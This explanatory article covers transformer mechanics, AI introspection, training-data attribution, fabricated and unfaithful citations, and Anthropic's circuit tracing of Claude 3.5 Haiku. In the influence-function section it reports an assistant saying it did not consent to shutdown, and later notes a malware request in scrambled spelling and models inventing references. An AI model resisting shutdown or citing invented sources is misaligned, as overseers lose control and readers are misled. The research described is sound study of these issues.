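# How language models produce their outputs, and whether they know why

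## How a model turns text into its next word, and what knowing why would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. To produce an answer, a program picks a piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer ends.

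A model generates explanations the same way it generates other text. If a user asks an assistant why it recommended one restaurant over another, the model produces the reply one piece at a time from probabilities, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reply matches what caused the recommendation. It could still match, depending on what the network computed when it made the recommendation and how much of that computation it can still access when explaining it.

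### One prompt, step by step

Nearly all current models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "We rowed to the bank and tied up the", into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes and produces. Each word here can be treated as one token, for a total of nine, though a rarer word might split into two or three. Every token has an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and for each entry the model stores a long list of numbers called the token's embedding.

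The embedding of "bank" is the same whether the text concerns rivers or money. Older systems used this single vector for both senses, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A transformer instead uses the embedding, together with a signal for the token's place in the sequence, as the starting value of a running vector at each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At first it encodes little more than which token is at that position, and each layer then adds to it. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 12 layers, and many later models have several times as many.

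A layer does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors that it gets by multiplying the stream by three matrices of learned numbers. (Learned numbers of this sort, all through the network, are the model's weights.) The layer then takes the dot product of the query at "bank" with the key at "bank" and at every earlier position, turns the resulting scores into weightings that add up to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted mix of values to the stream at "bank". For all positions at once:

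Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. If the key at "rowed" matches the query at "bank", information from "rowed" flows into the vector at "bank" and shifts it towards the riverside sense. Each layer runs many attention heads in parallel, so one can track grammar while another links pronouns to names. A mask blocks information from later words, so "bank" can draw on "rowed" but not on "tied".

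After attention, a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back to the stream.

At the top of the network only the last position matters for the next word. The model multiplies the residual stream at the final "the" by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix, and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, written z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

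p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting chosen by the operator, not learned in training. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 3 for "boat", 2 for "canoe" and 0 for "teller". At T = 1, the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47, and dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities. At T = 0.5, the logits double to 6, 4 and 0 before the exponential is taken, so the gaps between them widen.

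| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 3 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| canoe | 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| teller | 0 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

One run of the network from text to probabilities is called a forward pass, and the numbers it computes along the way are activations. Sampling then picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. At T = 1, about one run in four will continue with "canoe". The forward pass is identical whether the draw picks "canoe" or "boat". So the true answer to "why canoe?" is partly a random number and partly whatever gave "canoe" a probability of 0.26 and "teller" only 0.04. If "rowed to" were changed to "robbed", we would expect the probability of "teller" to rise.

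### Where the weights come from

The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, developers feed the network text, often trillions of tokens, and a program adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Van Duijn and colleagues write the goal as maximizing a sum of log-probabilities. This is the same as minimizing a loss, which is that sum with its sign reversed. For a single token, the loss is −ln p(actual next token).

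With the probabilities above, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.35, if the document continues with "boat", 1.35 if it continues with "canoe", and 3.35 if it continues with "teller". The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus one if that token is the actual next token. If the next token is "canoe", the derivatives are 0.71 for "boat", −0.74 for "canoe" and 0.04 for "teller". Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, which raises the score of "canoe" and lowers the other two, and the chain rule carries that correction back through every layer to every weight. The process then repeats for the next token in the document.

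The pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts text that people wrote. That text includes many accounts of why people did things, so a pretrained model can produce a fluent first-person explanation the same way it can produce a fluent recipe.

Pretraining alone yields a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it further on examples of instructions with good replies, using the same loss, and then usually on judgements of whole answers, which makes the preferred kinds of reply more probable. Post-training also shapes what a model outputs about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer-based language model because of such training, without inspecting its own architecture. Post-training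 changes the model's internal representations as well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a model before and after post-training and found that afterwards, representations of the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared while the network was still processing the user's message.

### Concepts as directions

Developers choose the architecture, the training text and the loss, but they don't program in concepts such as that of a riverbank. Training sets the weights through billions of small corrections. To a large extent, these corrections produce concepts in the form of directions in the space of activations.

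Layers pass results to one another through the residual stream. A layer writes to the stream by adding a vector, and a later layer reads from it by matrix multiplication, which is a set of dot products. A dot product measures how far one vector extends along another. So if an early layer adds a certain vector whenever the context is a riverside, any later layer can detect that by measuring along the same direction, whatever else the stream holds. A direction that separates riversides from financial institutions helps the model rank "boat" above "teller" in a riverside context, which lowers the loss, so training strengthens that direction.

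A direction or pattern of this kind is called a feature if it stands for something identifiable. Researchers have found features for basic properties, such as a word's part of speech or the number of characters in a line of text, and for specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The activations at one position are roughly a sum of many such vectors. A single feature usually spreads over many of the numbers, so an engineer learns very little by reading them one by one, and the people who built a model have to run experiments to find out what is in it.

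A simple way to find a direction is to compare two kinds of prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran prompts asking the model to talk about cats and prompts asking it to talk about anything, then extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. When they added that vector to the activations while the model was writing, it began mentioning cats unprompted. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers added the vector themselves. It doesn't show that every concept in a model has one clear direction.

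### What happens when a user asks "why did you say that?"

Suppose the model sampled "canoe" and the user asks why. The question is added to the text, and the network runs new forward passes over the longer sequence. The pass that led to "canoe" is over, but much of what it computed is still available, because the keys and values for all earlier positions remain in memory at every layer.

This memory is the key-value cache. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), a study of sharing internal states between models, describes it as the attention memory that a transformer builds over a context and consults while generating. Engineers use it to save time, since without it the network would have to recompute the whole text for each new token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) argues that the cache is also an internal state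 in the strict engineering sense, a summary of the past from which the system can continue. The argument relies on the mask, which prevents each position from receiving anything from positions to its right, so the activations at earlier positions do not change when new tokens arrive. While the model writes its explanation, attention can therefore read the same keys and values that were computed at the final "the" when the model was about to write "canoe". If a riverside feature was active there, it can influence the explanation.

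Some of the computation is not saved for later passes. Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream as it enters that layer, so the cache never includes what the last layer adds. It also excludes the logits, the probabilities and the random number. Only the chosen token is kept from the final step. A later pass cannot read the 0.71 for "boat", although it might compute something close to it afresh. In addition, a layer's keys and values can be read only by the same layer at later positions, so a result formed near the top of the network can re-enter the computation only near the top, where few layers are left to turn it into words.

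In ordinary use, the text and the weights determine everything in the cache. If the cache is deleted, running the same text through the same model produces the same numbers again. A person who has only the transcript has much less information. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* calls a model's output text "a lossy projection of a much richer internal state", and a different model that reads the transcript has to build its own activations from what the words preserve.

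Experimental evidence, as well as the model's architecture, indicates that traces in the cache can affect an answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a concept vector to the middle layers of the Qwen model only while it processed a first exchange whose wording they had set in advance. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The visible text was identical with and without the vector, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cache. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how information travels through the cache and the abstract of an earlier study of introspection, the probability rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

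So the route exists and can carry some information. How much it carries varies greatly with the prompt's wording, in ways the researchers could not fully explain. On a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A vector that an experimenter inserts at high strength is also very different from the ordinary causes of a restaurant recommendation.

Reading the cache would not settle whether a model knows why it produced an output. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that everything a language model does runs on its hidden states, the activations inside it. A model that labels a film review as positive is reading its own activations, but nobody concludes from this that it is introspecting. We need to know whether the words of an explanation depend on the computation they are meant to describe, or whether the model would have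 produced the same words whatever that computation had been.

### Four terms and a bowl of soup

Anna orders soup at lunch, and a friend asks her why. Suppose she chose it because she was cold. If she answers "I was cold", her explanation is faithful, because it names the factor that determined her choice. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. "The soup here is good" would satisfy most friends, even though it isn't why she ordered the soup.

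Her answer is also a grounded report if she gives it because she was cold, so that on a warm day, with the same order, she would have said something else. Suppose instead that she says "I was cold" because it is January and people say that about soup in January. The explanation is still faithful, since she was cold and that did decide her order, but it isn't grounded, because she got it right by luck or general knowledge.

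Now suppose Anna really chose the soup because it was at the top of the menu. She doesn't know this, and says she felt like something warm. This is confabulation, which means making up an explanation without access to the real cause. It differs from lying because she believes what she says.

To test for privileged access, we can compare Anna's account with the guesses of her friend, who saw the same menu, weather and order. If the friend can guess Anna's reasons as well as Anna can state them, her account gives no sign of any source that the friend lacks. If Anna regularly does better, she presumably has some way of knowing her own states that is unavailable to an observer with the same visible evidence. Researchers test models in the same way, by giving an outside predictor the same information and comparing its score with the model's.

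Examples of language models giving answers like the January one are easy to find. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. One or two of the other steps could loosely correspond to something in the network, since a rhyme in the opening couplet does affect the rhymes that follow. Comșa and Shanahan still think the model most plausibly produced the whole list by mimicking human writers, by far, and the detail about reading aloud makes that hard to dispute.

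Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a self-report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the internal state it describes. They accept as a minimal case a model that correctly infers its own sampling temperature from the text it has been producing. That report is grounded in the sense that a different temperature would have changed the text and so the report, but it involves no privileged access, because anyone reading the same text could make the same inference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria and rules out such cases because the internal state's influence on the report has to stay inside the network. Singh and colleagues set a still stricter standard, requiring internal representations that are about other internal representations.

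Here, a model is "aware" of the cause of an output if information about that cause reaches its report. This definition does not address what, if anything, it feels like to be a model. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* likewise studies the functional side and takes no position on experience.

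### How well people do

The obvious standard of comparison is how people explain their own choices, and those explanations are less reliable than most people suppose. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played any part.

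Another of their studies comes closer to what a language model does. Students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of target answers, such as "Tide" for detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

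Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about causes judge which ones would be plausible, rather than consulting a memory of the process. They are right when the true cause happens to be plausible and noticeable. A study using a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* supports this. Removing a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description believed it had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen the description beforehand predicted much the same effect, as one would expect if both groups were applying a common theory of what moves readers.

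These results show a tendency across a group, but they cannot prove that position decided any one shopper's choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect mistaken explanations in individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. On the others, many explained a choice they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as when they explained real ones. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had, which cannot have been their reasons for the original choice. A few described the face they had really picked,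 even though the other photograph was in front of them.

The extent of this "choice blindness" is now in doubt. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the experiment with 64 participants and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported a swap, and some participants had evidently noticed without saying so. The groups in the finest comparisons were small, in one case 11 people, but a low rate of reporting now looks like poor evidence that few people noticed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings case mistake what introspection could have been expected to reveal.

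The strongest evidence that people know why they choose as they do comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, which varied on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and, for each person, correlated them with the stated weights. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had on average predicted 0.44 for the homes.

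Morris and colleagues also tested people in the position of Anna's friend. New participants saw all the choices an earlier participant had made and earned a bonus for working out the weights behind them. They did worse than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 in average correlation for homes and 0.25 for films, which suggests that the choosers knew something beyond what they could infer from their behaviour. Accuracy still ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and no measured trait explained who did well. The choosers also had an advantage over the stocking shoppers, because the instructions had told them from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

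## What a model takes from its training documents, and whether it can name them

When a model answers that Mount Everest is 29,029 feet tall, the answer comes partly from training documents, which the model cannot consult when it runs because pretraining leaves it only with weights. Researchers who have the training data can search for those documents, a task called training-data attribution. They either look for text that matches the answer or estimate how much each document shifted the weights towards that answer.

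### Matching the text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does the first of these for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of the three models it covers, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about four and a half seconds per answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

The search is fast because its developers sort the corpus in advance. They treat the text from each position onwards as an entry and put all the entries in order, like words in a dictionary. If a phrase from the answer is missing, the entries on either side of where it would be show how much of it does occur. The program extends each word-for-word match between the answer and the training data as far as it can, then keeps the matches that are long and contain uncommon words. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and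 ranks them with a standard keyword-search formula.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words in the training data. A Tolkien-style story contained "I'm going on an adventure", which also occurs in Hobbit fan fiction. When the model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the tool matched a line of its working to a post-training document. That line calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10.

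Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the output. If a phrase occurs in thousands of documents, the model would probably have produced it without any one of them. Matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in copied code breaks up the matching stretches, so OLMoTrace did far worse than a rival method at finding the original for passages of more than 15 tokens.

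### Estimating a document's influence

The direct way to learn whether a document affected a model's answers is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. This requires a full training run for each document. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining.

Let θ stand for the weights, L(z, θ) for the training loss on a document z, and f(θ) for the log-probability of the answer. The influence of z on the answer is:

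I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ∇L(z, θ) lists how the loss on the document changes with each weight, so its negative is the direction in which training on that document moves the weights. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movement in directions where that loss would rise steeply. ∇f(θ) then converts the remaining movement into a change in the log-probability of the answer.

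Suppose a model had only one weight, with ∇L = −3, H = 10 and ∇f = 2. The influence would be −2 × 1/10 × (−3) = 0.6. In a training set of 1,000 documents, a second copy of z adds 1/1,000 of z's loss to the average training loss, so it would raise the log-probability by about 0.0006. Removing z would lower it by the same amount.

For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have 52 billion rows and as many columns. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) handled a model of that size with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from much smaller tables. They counted only the weights in the feed-forward networks, not those in attention, and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible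 loss, which doesn't happen with large models. The score therefore estimates a small adjustment near the final weights, and full retraining could give a different result.

The documents they found were still informative. In one test, an assistant had replied that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal is sorry that its human crew cannot stay. Larger models generally drew on more abstract similarities like this. Influence was also spread over many passages, so typical outputs did not seem to come from memorising a handful of them. Surprisingly, a passage had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the reverse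 order, with the words related to the answer before those related to the prompt.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare how models answer factual and reasoning questions. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was how high the tallest mountain is. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points.

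The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the 7-billion model and 30% of the time for the 35-billion model. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. But documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This was mostly not true of factual questions.

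Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models reasoned by applying procedures learned from many documents, rather than by looking up answers. They could rank only a sample of the training data, so decisive documents might have been missing. But they found that for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained worked steps of the answer that did not rank near the top.

### What later tests changed

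Both studies rely on influence scores to find the documents that mattered, but later work has cast doubt on whether the scores can do this. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the scores performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several more studies in which the scores only weakly matched the effects of changing the data.

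In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the scores by retraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a given fact, then looked at facts that only the model trained on all the sentences had learned. The removed sentences had evidently made a difference for those facts. Yet sentences naming both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, filled at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring places on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences found by one leading method named only one half. The scores did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars".

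Part of this may reflect how models learn facts rather than an error in the scores. Removing the sentences that contained the facts lowered accuracy on well-documented Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model can evidently get some facts right from scattered mentions and good guesses, so it is too simple to say that it learns a fact from the document that contains it.

For *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents were the source. EK-FAC recovered 70% of the true sources when each fact appeared in one document, but only 45% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

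This happens because the training loss produces almost no correction for a token that the model already predicts with near certainty. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore add almost nothing to a document's score, which mostly reflects the rest of the text. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with a version that does not shrink the correction for such tokens, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, a simple method recovered 100% of the true sources in one setting, up from 1%.

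If EK-FAC can miss true sources that are repeated often, the absence of answers from the top 500 documents is not strong evidence that the models did not use them. The frequent appearance of slope procedures near the top is harder to dismiss. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also supports the role of procedures, using a different kind of experiment. It reports that training a model first on abstract procedural data that contains no facts about the world improves what the model later learns from language, code and mathematics.

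### "It only repeats its training data"

A model memorises a text if it assigns the text a high probability because that exact text was in its training data. It generalises if the high probability comes from a pattern that also covers texts outside that data. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary prose, since either could lead a model to predict the end of a familiar sentence.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated memorisation from generalisation in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random data. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have stored something about it. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that GPT-type models stored up to about 3.6 bits per parameter. When the training data exceeded what a model could store, the model memorised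 particular examples less and began to generalise.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on what it has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits when small models had to memorise random labels.

If the highest figure holds for a model of 32 billion parameters, the size of the largest OLMo model that OLMoTrace covers, the model can store about 115 billion bits. With 4.6 trillion training tokens, that is one bit, enough to answer a single yes-or-no question, for every 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences. The model therefore cannot have kept most of its training text word for word, but it could have kept some passages, particularly ones that occur many times.

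So the phrase describes some outputs but not all of them. Models do reproduce stretches of text, and Ruis and colleagues note that a model may retrieve an answer that appeared often enough in its training data. But a model that computes (7 − 4) × 7 can rely on a procedure it learned from calculations with other numbers. The weaker claim that everything a model produces depends on its training is true, but it doesn't distinguish copying from calculation.

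### Asking the model for its sources

The methods so far for tracing a fact to its source need access to the training documents. A model asked where it learned the height of Everest has only its weights and the current text, and ordinary training puts no record of sources in either. Each training step adds up the corrections from many documents and applies the total to the weights, without recording which document each correction came from. Later steps then change the same weights again. The loss favours naming the source only if the name is part of the text. The key-value cache can preserve a trace of the model retrieving the fact, but not of how the fact got into the weights. Similarly, many people know that Everest is the highest mountain but can't say who told them.

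But the training text contains millions of references, so a model can write a convincing one. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. They counted any existing paper as real, even if it didn't suit the passage. This mattered because 50 of the removed references were themselves fabricated. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that did not exist. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

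Responses often gave false details about real papers. When a response named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. One likely reason is that other papers often name only the first author when citing a paper, so that name appears in the training text far more often than the others.

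Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Declining was sensible, but it doesn't show that the model could distinguish references it had learned from those it hadn't. Post-training could have taught it to be cautious about references in general, and when it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated.

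Newer models can give users more false references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models without internet access. In every pair, the newer model fabricated more references per response, largely because it cited much more. The paper conjectures that training with search tools taught the newer models to cite, and that they continue to do so when the tools are absent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with web search still invent some references. It also cites an audit of three language-technology conferences in which the share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

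A model can cite a real paper that supports its claim, but the citation is unfaithful if the model didn't get the claim from that paper. A reader can still use the paper to check the claim. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for unfaithful citations by giving models relevant passages with each question, then replacing a value in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking again. If the model reported the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory.

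Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of these, about as often as when they had used the passages, so the presence of a citation did not show which source the model had used. In this test, the citations on answers from memory had to be wrong, because the original date no longer appeared in any passage.

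However, in about a quarter of its cases, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave both the date in the passage and the date it had learned in training, and noted that the passage seemed wrong. It could therefore distinguish information in the passage from information learned in training, at least when the two disagreed, but this is a much coarser distinction than naming a training document.

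### Training a model to cite

Ordinary training leaves out the link between facts and their sources, so researchers have tried adding it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) used a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 100,000 synthetic documents about fictitious people. Each document had an identifier made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained the model on all the documents, then trained it to answer questions about half of them with citations, and tested it on the other half.

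Putting the identifier once at the end of a document helped little by itself, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. With the identifier after every sentence, the model named the right document first in 47% of the cases where its answer was correct. Questions about two people with the same surname produced largely different identifiers, so the model was not just guessing from surnames.

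Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Cite Pretrain* that the sentence-by-sentence method helped much less with real text. They trained models on Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and new fictional documents, using titles as identifiers. A large set of synthetic exercises worked better. These restated the facts in different ways and trained the models in both directions, from a title to its facts and from a fact to its title. The table compares two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, one trained with titles simply added to the documents and one with the exercises, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no special training.

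| Model and training | Science: answer score | Science: correct citations (%) | Wikipedia: answer score | Wikipedia: supporting citations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no special training | 93.0 | 0.0 | 52.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, titles added | 65.7 | 2.4 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with exercises | 66.6 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

GPT-4.1 gave far better answers than the Qwen models but cited none of the right science papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the Qwen models could choose only from titles in the corpus. Citing Wikipedia was easier for all the models, because an article's title is often just the name of its subject.

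To check for such guessing on the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues sorted the questions by how closely the true title resembled the question and answer, compared with the other titles. Where the resemblance helped least, the trained model still cited correctly about 40% of the time, so it had learned real links between facts and documents. Showing a model the same documents more often, without the exercises, did not teach it to name the sources of its own answers. Its success at naming a document when given the full text rose from 27% to 75%, but its success at naming the source of its own answer fell from 8% to 6%. With the exercises, success at that second task reached 54%.

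Each fact in Khalifa's synthetic documents appeared in only one document, so a correct citation identified the source. With Wikipedia and the web, many of the facts probably appeared in the Qwen model's original training data, before the researchers attached any titles. The model could then learn to name a document that contains a fact it had learned from another source. To test whether such a citation is a grounded report, researchers would have to remove the cited document, retrain the model, and see whether the answer changes along with the citation.

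## How Claude 3.5 Haiku found a capital, planned a rhyme and added 36 and 59

Training documents help explain where a model's abilities came from, but to find out what the network does in a particular forward pass, researchers have to trace the computation from the prompt to the output. Anthropic published two papers on this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In one example, a simple sum, the researchers also asked Haiku how it had reached its answer.

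### Building a readable copy

Haiku's neurons, the units inside its feed-forward networks, are hard to label because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward networks using features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones.

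The training loss combines the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real output with a penalty for using many features at once. Because of the penalty, only about 235 features are active at each token. A researcher can give a feature a label such as "Texas" by looking at the texts that activate it.

The transcoder and the original attention layers together form a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction at each point so that the activations match the original's exactly. These corrections appear as "error nodes", which affect the output but have no known meaning. The researchers also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) at their values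 in the original model.

With those fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a single multiplication:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the weight linking it to the target. If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 3 to the "Texas" feature's input. An attribution graph draws the features as points and these contributions as arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to the output token. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the points that matter least. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

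The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or add a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

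The biggest gap is in attention, because the method fixes the attention patterns. A graph therefore shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the prompt but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Error nodes can also hide important steps. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model may give an answer because something has switched a feature off.

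*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested transcoders on a toy network whose workings were already known. The transcoder could reproduce the network's behaviour while turning a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step links. The usual penalties on active features encourage this, because one feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of features. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models. An arrow that runs straight from input to output is therefore weaker evidence than an intermediate step confirmed by a test in the original model.

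### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this without working out which state Dallas is in if its training text mentioned Dallas and Austin together often enough.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups feed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

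Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing each group in Haiku. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku produced words that were not capitals.

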